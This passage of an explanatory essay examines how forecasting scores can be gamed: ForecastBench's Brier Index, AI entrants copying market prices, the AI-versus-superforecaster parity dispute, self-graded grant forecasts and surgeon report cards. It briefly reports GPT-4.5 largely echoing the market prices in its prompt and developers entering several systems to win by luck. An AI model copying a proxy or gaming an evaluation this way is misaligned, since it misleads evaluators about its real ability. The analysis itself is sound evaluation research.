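Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average adjusted score).

On the index, a perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets about 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, but withdrew the claim after readers found a mistake. With one question, the index depends on the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, so forecasters do best by rounding to 0% or 100%. This distortion shrinks quickly as questions are added. With ten independent questions that each have a 70% chance of resolving yes, the best forecast is very close to 70%. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions.

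### Making entrants answer everything

All the teams in a round get the same 500 questions and have 24 hours to answer them, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. A system must answer at least 95% of them to appear on the leaderboard, and the institute enters 50% for any missing forecast.

ForecastBench scores a blank as a 50% forecast. This removes the gain from skipping hard questions, because an entrant could have said 50% anyway. If the market correctly puts an event at 5%, an entrant who leaves the question blank gets a Brier score of 0.25, about 0.20 worse than the 0.0475 they could expect from forecasting 5%. The Good Judgment Project instead filled gaps with the group's average score, which let weak forecasters benefit from other people's work.

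Teams can still choose which rounds to enter and how many systems to submit. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters object that AI developers get several attempts. More attempts give a team more chances to get lucky, especially if its systems make different bets on the same underlying event.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coin tosses. A hidden fair coin decides whether a series of visible tosses will come up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Nobody knows which, so 50% is the right forecast for every visible toss. One forecaster always gives heads a 50% chance, another 67%, and a third 33%. On the log score, where higher is better, the first forecaster's expected score is −0.69 per toss. Of the other two, the one who guessed the hidden coin correctly has an expected score of −0.64, and the one who guessed wrong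 has −0.87.

The two gamblers do worse on average, with an expected score of about −0.75, but over a long series one of them will almost certainly finish first, so a team that entered both would nearly always beat the forecaster who said 50%. Adjusting for question difficulty doesn't help, because it subtracts the same amount from everyone's score. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing systems over several separate periods, with forecasts made on different dates, so that a single election can't decide the ranking. ForecastBench's frequent rounds allow this, but some systems enter only one. In Murphy's sample of two rounds, xAI's Grok 4.20 had entered one and Foresight-32B, from Lightning Rod Labs, had entered the other.

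Paleka and colleagues found no clear evidence that AI systems gamble in this way. But a developer wouldn't need to intend it, because if many systems lean in different directions, the one that happens to lean the right way will rank highest.

### Copying the market price

The institute lets AI systems use any tools on its main leaderboard, the Tournament leaderboard. Their prompts also include the market price from the day the institute chose the questions, ten days before forecasts are due.

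In October 2025 GPT-4.5 had the best score of any AI system on market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that it was largely copying the market prices it had seen. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and half were within 0.5 percentage points of them. On 26 of 122 questions, its forecast matched the price exactly.

*The copier line* calculates the score a system would get by copying every price. In August 2026 that score was 70.9 on the Brier Index, and three-quarters of leaderboard entries scored no higher. The institute also runs some of its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the prices. Their median score was 51.5 without the prices, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with them, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying the prices.

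The analysis then tested 527 entries against the market price on the due date. With so many tests, some entries would look better or worse than the market by luck, so the author used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

This test was hard because the price on the due date reflects ten more days of news than the price in the prompt. The older prices had a Brier score of 0.0843, against 0.0767 for the newer ones, so a system that copied the price in its prompt would lose by 0.0076. Some of the 442 may have lost for this reason, although systems with web access could have looked up the latest price.

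Without the correction, two of the strongest entries beat the market. A May 2026 system from the company Cassi AI beat it by 0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median forecast beat it by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). *The copier line* argues that these two deserve a separate test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human reference since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention because it already had a high score on much the same data.

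Murphy found something similar by comparing forecasters with a simple non-AI method on the same questions. The method repeats the market price on market questions and gives the historical frequency on dataset questions. Earlier versions of Cassi's system, Grok and Foresight did not significantly beat it overall. Murphy's own system did, by 3.4 index points. Its advantage was clear on dataset questions, but its 2.3-point lead on market questions could have been luck. Murphy tested the system on past events, using filters to keep later information out of its searches.

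*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It estimates that leading AI models added almost no information to market prices, that larger models did no better, and that superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the leading models. The superforecaster estimate comes from a single round, so its size is uncertain.

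A sensible forecaster should use a market price when it is the best evidence available, so a system that copies one isn't necessarily at fault. The superforecasters saw prices for their market questions too. But a good score doesn't show whether a system could forecast without the market. Paleka and colleagues recommend openly giving every AI system the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it. ForecastBench's adjusted score already measures this improvement on market questions, but readers can't tell from the Brier Index alone which entries beat the price.

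### Easier credit on hard questions

Subtracting the market's error is fair only if a forecaster's performance relative to the market stays the same on easy and hard questions. *The copier line* found that it doesn't. On questions where the market's Brier score was 0.10 worse, the average entrant's was only about 0.067 worse. The adjustment subtracts the full 0.10, so moving to those harder questions would improve the entrant's adjusted score by about 0.033 without any more skill.

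The market's Brier score depends partly on surprising outcomes, so the author also grouped questions by price, which anyone can see in advance. The average entrant came closest to the market on questions priced near 50% and fell furthest behind on near-certain ones. The difference between these two gaps was 0.035, about twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. If average entrants could choose their questions, they could raise their adjusted scores by choosing uncertain ones, whereas a plain Brier score rewards choosing near-certain ones. They can't do this within a round because they must answer nearly every question.

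The mix of questions could still distort a comparison between rounds, but it seems to have had little effect on the superforecasters. Strong forecasters' results varied less with price, by 0.013 instead of 0.035. The superforecasters had fewer near-certain questions than the full pool and more with middling prices, but these differences had nearly offsetting effects on their score. Correcting for the mix would increase their lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

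The adjustment also leaves more room for improvement on some questions than on others. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster perfectly predicts which rare events will happen but says 50% on the other questions, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another says 5% for every rare event but lowers the Brier score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. Subtracting difficulty lowers both averages equally, so the second forecaster still ranks higher. A developer who wants a high rank should therefore work on questions with chances near 50%, even if customers care more about rare disasters.

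Scores also depend on which questions have resolved. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can count towards a score in 2026 only if it resolves early, usually because the event has happened. Until the other questions resolve, these early resolutions favour forecasters who give high probabilities, like the optimist in Metaculus's example.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

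In October 2025 the superforecasters led GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and predicted that AI would catch up in November 2026. By March 2026, with more data and the new index, its estimate had moved to May 2027. Switching to the new index alone accounted for two months of the delay, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

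In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the closest overall, with a p-value of 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system had also become the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

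A high p-value means only that the test didn't find a difference. On market questions, the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market is wide, from 0.0016 to 0.0354, because so few of their questions have resolved. Cassi's advantage over the superforecasters is less than 0.005, which is far too small to show who is better. The institute acknowledged that the intervals overlapped substantially and that the comparison with 2024 became less reliable over time.

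Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejected the claim of parity later that month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are about the test's design, and their merit doesn't depend on who makes them.

Good Judgment's main objection is that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The difficulty adjustment can allow for different questions, but not for how well the same people could have forecast under better conditions. They worked mostly alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* says that about eight people answered each question, under severe time pressure, while even the company's basic client projects use at least 16. AI systems face a deadline too, but 24 hours is much tighter for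 a person with hundreds of questions to answer than for a computer program. The July result therefore compares AI systems with superforecasters under the 2024 conditions, and is weaker evidence of how AI systems compare with a well-organised team.

Good Judgment also says the questions favour AI. Developers now know the templates for dataset questions and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters couldn't do. Some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute agrees that AI may have an advantage on dataset questions, so it presents the result on market questions as more significant.

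Good Judgment's complaint about copying market prices works better as a warning about what AI systems can do without those prices than as an argument that AI had an unfair advantage, because the superforecasters saw the prices too. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and, according to its output, relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. But interest rates are one of the company's best subjects, so this doesn't show that they would beat the market on ForecastBench's questions.

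Both sides have quoted index scores that can change without anyone forecasting differently. In April, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts were the same and their lead over the market was still 0.0173. The score fell because the average question difficulty, which the institute adds back to every forecaster's error, had risen by 37% as more questions resolved. Good Judgment also calculated that the AI system's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's average difficulty, the same gap would make it only about 33% larger.

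Comparing AI systems and people on the same questions would avoid these problems, but it can introduce others. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran their AI system on the questions that the superforecasters had answered in July 2024 and found no significant difference between its results and theirs. They ran it after many of the outcomes were known, so they had to keep later information away from the system. This can be hard. When Paleka and colleagues limited a search to pages from before October 2024, it returned one that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that month.

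The institute could avoid both problems by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions on the same day. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but does not seem to have published results by early December. Good Judgment expects little from another round like the one in 2024. It proposes an open competition in which people and AI systems keep updating their forecasts on questions chosen by the governments and companies that need the answers.

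## Predictions people write for themselves: a funder's grant forecasts

Forecasters on ForecastBench and in the Good Judgment Project answered questions that other people wrote, and other people decided what had happened. Many people who track their own predictions write the questions, make the forecasts and judge the outcomes themselves. The best-documented example is Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, its staff began recording numerical forecasts about their decisions, especially grants, in early 2016.

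According to *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), the employee who investigates a possible grant writes a recommendation, which has an optional section for predictions. Each prediction needs a statement and a probability, and ideally a date. For example, one employee gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. The employee who made a prediction usually marks it true or false later, because they are the funder's main contact with the grantee and the most likely to know what happened.

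### What the funder found

By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were due. They had marked 382 true and 361 false, and closed 115 without a verdict. The other 487 were overdue. In the table, a forecast on a boundary, such as 20%, counts in the lower row.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
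| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Calibration was good except in the top row, where only five of eight predictions came true. Eight is a small sample, but if each prediction had a 95% chance of coming true, three or more would fail less than 1% of the time. When Prieto posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that several other rows also leaned slightly towards overconfidence. Prieto then fitted a line through the ten points. Its slope was probably a little below 1 (95% interval 0.772 to 0.996), which means the forecasts were somewhat too extreme.

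The average Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. Prieto's slides for a workshop in June, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), split it into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the frequencies in the table. Resolution measures how much those frequencies differ from one another, and is zero if a forecaster's 20% predictions come true as often as their 80% predictions. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all predictions that came true, here about half. The staff were well calibrated, but their resolution was only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspected that their resolution was low because good resolution takes research, and staff made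 most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

A reader on the forum suggested that staff might also have picked the questions they were least sure about. Someone who expects a charity to hire about ten people may ask whether it will hire at least ten, and put the chance at 50%. They would score 0.25 however much they knew about the charity. The choice of questions can therefore make a record look worse as well as better. Only 52 of the 743 forecasts were in the top or bottom row, so staff do not seem to have filled their records with near-certain events.

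As of early December 2026, Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published newer accuracy figures. Its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants, according to the 2026 page on its Forecasting Fund, which supported outside forecasting work until it closed on 30 March.

### Choosing, wording and judging the questions

Prieto warns that employees may choose events that are easy to predict, or judge unclear outcomes in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. One possible sign of selection in the review is that the staff's long-range forecasts were about as accurate as their short-range ones, although forecasts usually get worse as the time until the outcome grows. Prieto suggests that staff wrote long-range predictions only when the outcome seemed reasonably predictable. On PredictionBook, where users choose their own questions, long-range forecasts had better Brier scores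 than short-range ones, while in the Good Judgment Project they were less accurate. This fits Prieto's explanation, but the two platforms also differ in other ways.

Some of the 115 predictions without a verdict were too vague to judge. Others would have taken too long to check, depended on a condition that was never met, or concerned grants that the funder never made. Prieto had no figures on how common each reason was. The 487 overdue predictions could matter more. Many belonged to active grants, which staff normally review only when considering a renewal. If the overdue predictions had an average Brier score of 0.30, the combined record would be no better than saying 50% every time. There is no particular reason to expect a score that bad, but the published average covers only 55% of the predictions that were due.

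Staff can also influence some of the outcomes they predict. One staff member gave an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew a grant, and would normally have a say in that decision.

The charity evaluator GiveWell had a related problem with deadlines. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved. The calibration was similar to Open Philanthropy's, with unlikely events happening slightly more often than predicted and likely ones slightly less often. But some forecasts were about GiveWell's own future analyses, which its researchers had not finished in time. In January 2022 they gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, they would estimate a water-treatment programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. They had no new estimate by April 2023, and GiveWell planned to check the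 prediction once it had one, which would change the question's deadline. Researchers who predict the results of their own experiments would also control when those results arrive.

### How to manufacture calibration

Suppose an employee predicts a 50% chance that a charity will open an office by June, and a 50% chance that it won't. Exactly one of these will come true. Someone who writes a hundred such pairs will be perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of their 50% predictions will come true, but they will have told the funder nothing. About half of the predictions by Open Philanthropy's staff came true even without such pairs. Prieto notes that answering 50% every time would therefore have given them almost perfect calibration and no resolution.

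This trick shows up in the Brier score, because all those forecasts score 0.25. But a forecaster can get a very good Brier score by predicting only routine events, such as a well-funded charity still existing next month. If 99% of these events happen and the forecaster says 99% each time, they are calibrated, sound confident and score 0.0099. Their resolution is zero, because all their predictions have the same probability, but they can raise it by rewording half of them to give a 1% chance that the charity will have closed. Half of the statements then have a 99% chance and half have a 1% chance, so the resolution rises to 0.24 out of a possible 0.25, even though the forecaster knows no more than before.

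A forecaster can also repair a bad record by adding easy predictions. Suppose only 12 of someone's 20 predictions at 80% have come true, or 60%. They then predict 20 near-certain events, also at 80%, and all 20 happen. Now 32 of 40 predictions have come true, which is exactly 80%, and the average Brier score has improved from 0.28 to 0.16. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) discusses this incentive to deliberately misstate later forecasts to cancel out earlier errors.

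Forecasters can look better calibrated by hiding what they know, even when they don't choose the questions. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which events have true probabilities spread between one-third and two-thirds. An honest forecaster gives each event a slightly different probability, so each forecast is in its own group. A single event either happens or doesn't, so the frequency in each group is 0% or 100%, at least 33 percentage points from the forecast. Someone who says 50% every time has one large group, with a frequency close to 50%, and looks much better calibrated. Grouping forecasts into ranges, as Open Philanthropy does, makes the honest forecaster look better. But Hartline and colleagues prove that under all the earlier measures they consider, replacing every forecast with the forecaster's average never increases the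 measured error, whatever the outcomes.

A proposed new measure rewards honesty. It splits the forecasts into two groups at a random threshold, squares the total error in each group, and averages over all possible thresholds. However, an honest forecaster's expected error is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the number of questions, where p is the forecast probability, so choosing easy questions, with p near 0 or 1, still lowers the error.

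Calibration over a long period does not prove knowledge either. According to *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024), Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with no information about the events can still make calibrated forecasts, whatever process generates the events. Calibration helps a funder understand what its staff mean by 70%, but it is a poor basis for ranking them.

### Writers who publish annual predictions

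Some journalists and bloggers publish a list of predictions each January and grade it in December. The journalist Matthew Yglesias made 50 predictions for 2025 and gave each an 80% chance. In *What I got wrong in 2025*, Yglesias (2026) reports that 34 or 35 came true, depending on who judges. If the predictions were independent and each had an 80% chance of coming true, 35 or fewer would come true about 6% of the time, and 34 or fewer about 3% of the time. Whether the result is statistically significant evidence of overconfidence at the usual 5% level therefore depends on how one prediction is judged.

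Only four of Yglesias's ten predictions about foreign elections came true. If those ten had been about routine events that all happened, the total would have been 40 or 41 out of 50, almost exactly the promised 80%. The disappointing result suggests that Yglesias didn't pad the list, but a reader who saw 40 out of 50 couldn't have known whether it reflected good judgment or easy questions.

Vox's Future Perfect team attached a probability to each of its 25 predictions for 2025. Walsh and Matthews (2025) report 19 correct calls, four incorrect and two undecided in *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025*. Vox counts a prediction below 50% as correct if the event doesn't happen, so the team got as much credit for giving a 5% chance that Congress would abolish the Department of Education as for a bolder call. At least ten of the 19 correct calls were about events that the team thought unlikely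 and that didn't happen. The team's probabilities implied that two or three of those ten events would happen, so the fact that none did is slight evidence that the probabilities were too high.

The writers also judged their own results. They had given a 30% chance that Congress would repeal the Affordable Care Act, which expanded health insurance, and had defined repeal as meeting at least three of five conditions. Dylan Matthews judged that the law Congress passed met two, so the prediction counted as correct. Readers could check his judgment only because the conditions were in print.

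Readers can learn more from a forecaster's score when other people forecast the same list. *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, gives the blogger's Brier scores, where lower is better, as 0.12 on Vox's questions and 0.21 on those of the Astral Codex Ten contest. The crowd scored about 0.07 and 0.17. The crowd was ahead by a similar amount on both lists, so the blogger's better score on Vox's questions came from an easier list.

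Predictions without probabilities are harder to assess. The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI, graded ten of its 2025 forecasts as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its hit rate was 20% or 70%, depending on whether partial hits count. The publishers say they could score well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen, but they prefer riskier predictions they can learn from when they're wrong. That policy is reasonable, but it means a low hit rate doesn't necessarily show poor judgment.

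Readers also rarely see the predictions a writer considered and dropped, unless the writer discloses them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has graded a list of long-range predictions for eight years, has said that he almost included a date by which bitcoin would fall to $200. He left it out for lack of expertise, and now calls that a wise decision.

### Which checks could help

A reader on the forum proposed that a second employee read each grant recommendation and ask its writer for predictions. This would stop writers from choosing only comfortable questions, and the answers would be more useful to whoever approves the grant. Prieto replied that the funder was already trying something similar, but it would be hard to expand. The second employee needs to understand the grant, the writer has little time to explain it, and much of the information is confidential. The funder does not seem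 to have published the results of the trial.

An easier check is to choose part of the question at random. Another reader rolled dice to set thresholds, such as the number of countries in which a grantee would have staff. The writer still chooses the subject but can no longer pick a threshold that makes the outcome nearly certain or about 50% likely.

Having outsiders forecast the same events would also reveal padding, because an employee can't beat an outsider by much on a routine event. In 2024, GiveWell began posting some of its forecasts on Metaculus, with $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments rather than accuracy. Prieto worried that outsiders would know too little about individual grants, and that those who helped judge outcomes might annoy grantees by pressing them for information.

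Outside forecasts have since become much cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, whereas hiring superforecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. A funder could now get a reference forecast for every prediction. But Alexander thinks researchers still need to learn how well AI systems do on less traditional questions. There may also be little public information about a small charity's hiring plans, so an employee who had just spoken to the charity could beat the AI system simply by having better information.

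Keeping the results out of performance reviews would reduce the temptation to inflate them. Prieto was "very scared of Goodhart's Law", which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it, and thought the process left "plenty of room for gaming". Open Philanthropy gave employees their own accuracy figures as feedback, but Prieto doesn't say whether managers used them in reviews. The small number of near-certain predictions in the 2022 data is encouraging, but the same people might behave differently if their pay depended on their scores.

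Employees make their predictions while asking for a grant to be approved, so they may exaggerate its chances to win support. A proper score would penalise that, but the penalty matters less if no one else sees the score. The 2022 table shows no clear sign of exaggeration in predictions below 70%, and outcomes fell only slightly short of predictions between 70% and 80%.

The funder could also require the same few predictions for every grant, such as whether the grantee will meet its main target on time and whether it will still be operating in two years. Staff could no longer skip awkward questions, though they could still set an easy target unless someone else chose it. Staff would also still choose which grants to recommend. Established charities are usually more predictable than new organisations, so rewarding low Brier scores would give staff a reason to avoid new organisations.

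## Heart surgery and biomedical grants: evidence that evaluation changes which work is taken on

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have tested whether recording forecasts changed which grants its staff recommended. Economists have studied similar choices about which work to take on in two other professions. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, and surgeons could improve their figures by turning away patients who were likely to die. Biomedical scientists have to renew their grants every few years, so they may avoid projects that could fail to produce results by then.

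### How New York adjusted for sicker patients

The report cards covered coronary artery bypass surgery, which uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates in December 1990 and individual surgeons' in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992.

A surgeon who accepts the sickest patients will usually lose more of them, so both states adjusted for patients' health. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, describe New York's method. Hospitals record whether each patient has any of about 40 conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure. A statistical model uses these records to estimate each patient's chance of dying in hospital, and the average of those chances is the hospital's expected death rate. Then

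risk-adjusted death rate = (actual death rate ÷ expected death rate) × statewide average.

Between 1991 and 1999 the statewide average was 2.55%. The table compares two imaginary hospitals.

| | Hospital with sicker patients | Hospital with healthier patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 4% | 2% |
| Expected death rate | 5% | 1.5% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 2.0% | 3.4% |

The expected death rate serves the same purpose as question difficulty in a forecasting tournament. If the model were perfect, surgeons of average skill would expect the same adjusted rate whichever patients they took. But *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) explains why surgeons might still avoid the sickest patients.

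Surgeons can see risk factors that the model omits, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. Suppose an average surgeon has 100 patients and the model correctly predicts 2.55 deaths. The surgeon then accepts ten more patients whose predicted chance of dying is 10% but whose real chance is 20%. The surgeon can now expect 4.55 deaths while the model predicts 3.55, so the adjusted rate rises from 2.55% to about 3.3%.

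Weak surgeons have another reason to prefer healthier patients. Skill probably matters more in difficult cases, so a weak surgeon who takes only routine ones is harder to tell apart from a good one.

Luck also affects a surgeon's adjusted rate, even if the model is right on average. For a surgeon with 100 typical patients, one extra death raises the rate by one percentage point. A patient with probability p of dying adds p(1 − p) to the variance in the number of deaths, so a patient with a 20% risk adds about eight times as much as one with a 2% risk. Surgeons who fear coming last more than they want to come first will therefore prefer the lower-risk patient.

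### Healthier patients in the operating theatre

Dranove and colleagues tested for this with records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. The records covered about 1.77 million heart attack patients and 968,000 bypass patients from 1987 to 1994. They measured how ill patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before admission. They then compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in all other states and, as a check, in three neighbouring states.

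They also needed a group of patients that hospitals couldn't select. Surgeons usually plan a bypass in advance, but a heart attack is an emergency, and the hospital where the patient first arrives almost always admits them. If older people in the two states had simply become healthier, the change would also appear in the records of heart attack patients.

| Average cost of hospital care in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
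|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, three neighbouring states | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

After allowing for national trends and differences between hospitals, the study estimates that the report cards lowered the average severity of illness among patients selected for bypass surgery by 3.7% to 5.3%. The range depends on how the researchers measured illness and when they assumed the report cards took effect.

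A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and the whole increase was among healthier patients, those who had not been in hospital the year before. For sicker patients, the chance stayed about the same relative to all other states and fell by about one percentage point relative to neighbouring states. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery with a small balloon.

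The extra operations did little for healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse. The rate at which sicker patients returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.1 percentage points, while the rate for healthier patients fell slightly, a difference of 2.3 points. The average rate was 9.4%. Sicker patients also had more repeat heart attacks. Their death rate within a year rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but did not rise significantly under the other.

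The evidence that surgeons chose healthier patients is stronger than the evidence on how much harm this did. Angioplasties for sicker patients fell by only 1.5 to 1.7 points, so even if every missed procedure had led to a readmission for heart failure, this would not explain the full 2.1-point rise in those readmissions. Dranove and colleagues suggest that treatment delays and other changes they could not observe made up the difference. Something else happening in the two states at the same time may also have contributed.

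Surgeons reported avoiding risky patients. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. In another survey, which Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) review in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 66% of New York's cardiac surgeons said they would be less willing to do a high-risk bypass than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, for which the state did not publish results. This comparison is not clear-cut, because a torn aorta is an emergency and surgeons may feel they have less choice about whether to operate.

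### Why other studies found little avoidance

Peterson, DeLong and colleagues also used Medicare data in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (1998), but reached a much more favourable conclusion. Between 1987 and 1992 the share of older New Yorkers who left the state for bypass surgery fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, whereas it would be expected to rise if local surgeons were turning people away. Heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33%, compared with 19% nationally.

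Some of these findings are compatible with those of Dranove and colleagues, who also found that the number of operations rose. Adding healthy patients would increase the total even if surgeons became more reluctant to treat sick ones. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had surgery, they found that the one-year death rate fell by about one percentage point, which they attribute to the healthier mix of patients. A falling death rate among patients surgeons chose to treat can mislead in the same way as a good Brier score on questions a forecaster chose to answer.

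The studies disagree about the patients' health. Peterson and colleagues found that the average risk of New York's bypass patients, as measured before surgery, was rising, and that deaths fell anyway. Their data end in 1992, the year New York first published results for individual surgeons, which may explain part of the disagreement. According to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*, they warned that surgeons might have changed their habits since then. Previous hospital costs are also a crude measure of illness, and might have changed for reasons unrelated to the risk of surgery.

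Cutler and colleagues compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first flagged a hospital for an unusually high death rate, the hospital treated about five fewer bypass patients a month, a drop of 10%. Nearly all of the drop was among patients with a below-average risk of dying. The number of high-risk patients did not change, which suggests that healthier patients and their doctors were avoiding these hospitals, not that the hospitals were avoiding sick patients.

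If all of New York's surgeons became equally cautious, this comparison would miss the change, because hospitals with bad reports would look no different from the others. Cutler and colleagues also measured risk from the conditions hospitals recorded, so they couldn't tell whether surgeons were choosing the healthiest patients within the high-risk group.

Risk-adjusted death rates at hospitals with bad reports fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first year, from an average of 3.8% before the report. Some of this was probably a return to normal, since a hospital is more likely to get a bad report in an unlucky year. But the lower rates lasted for three years, and some hospitals may have provided better care. Report cards could therefore have improved surgery at the worst hospitals while making it harder for some very sick people to get treatment.

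### Changing what the report cards counted

New York responded to the problem by excluding from its public figures patients in cardiogenic shock, a condition with very low blood pressure and an extremely high risk of death. The exclusion began in 2006, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018). Leivaditis and colleagues report that excluding heart attack patients in shock has been associated with less avoidance, although some other high-risk groups may still go without treatment. The exclusion also means that the public figures no longer show how well hospitals treat the excluded patients.

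Another option is to grade hospitals but not individual surgeons. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, points out that a hospital report card may encourage surgeons to pass each patient to the colleague best suited to the case, whereas a personal one may encourage them to avoid risky patients. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, a professional body, gives its public star ratings to hospital programmes. But a hospital can still improve its rating by refusing difficult patients.

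Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness, whether or not they have surgery. If a hospital refused to operate on a heart attack patient who then died, the death would still count on its record. This resembles ForecastBench's rule that a blank answer counts as a forecast. California and Wisconsin did report by illness, and the study found no robust evidence that their hospitals avoided sick patients. But those reports used less detailed data, and the federal government was already publishing similar reports, so they may have had too little influence to cause avoidance.

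### Scientists who had time to fail

Grant renewals put a similar pressure on scientists, because a funder sees what a project produced but may not know how difficult it was. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appoints scientists for renewable five-year terms, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, usually pays for a specific project for three to five years and is less forgiving at renewal.

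Howard Hughes chooses exceptional scientists, so they would probably do better than average under any system. The researchers therefore compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards. They estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from characteristics such as earlier publications, and gave more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled the appointees. They then compared how each group's work changed after the appointments, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in productivity between the groups.

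Appointment increased the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The appointees also had 35% more "flops", which were papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for age. The researchers interpreted the increase in both hits and flops as a sign that the appointees had taken more risks.

The flops are weaker evidence of exploration than they first appear, because someone who writes 39% more papers would be expected to have about 39% more flops without taking any extra risk. The hits are harder to explain by higher output alone, because the share of papers in the top 1% also rose by about two-fifths (1.96 ÷ 1.39 = 1.41). More direct evidence of exploration is that the appointees moved further from their earlier subjects and used newer keywords.

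The study can't show that tolerance of failure caused the difference. The institute's judges may have recognised scientists who were about to make a breakthrough, something past publications wouldn't reveal. The appointees gained money, prestige and detailed feedback along with their freedom, so the separate effect of each is unknown. The scientists were already among the best in their fields, so a less selective programme might get more flops without as many hits.

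### Whether riskier grants are harder to renew

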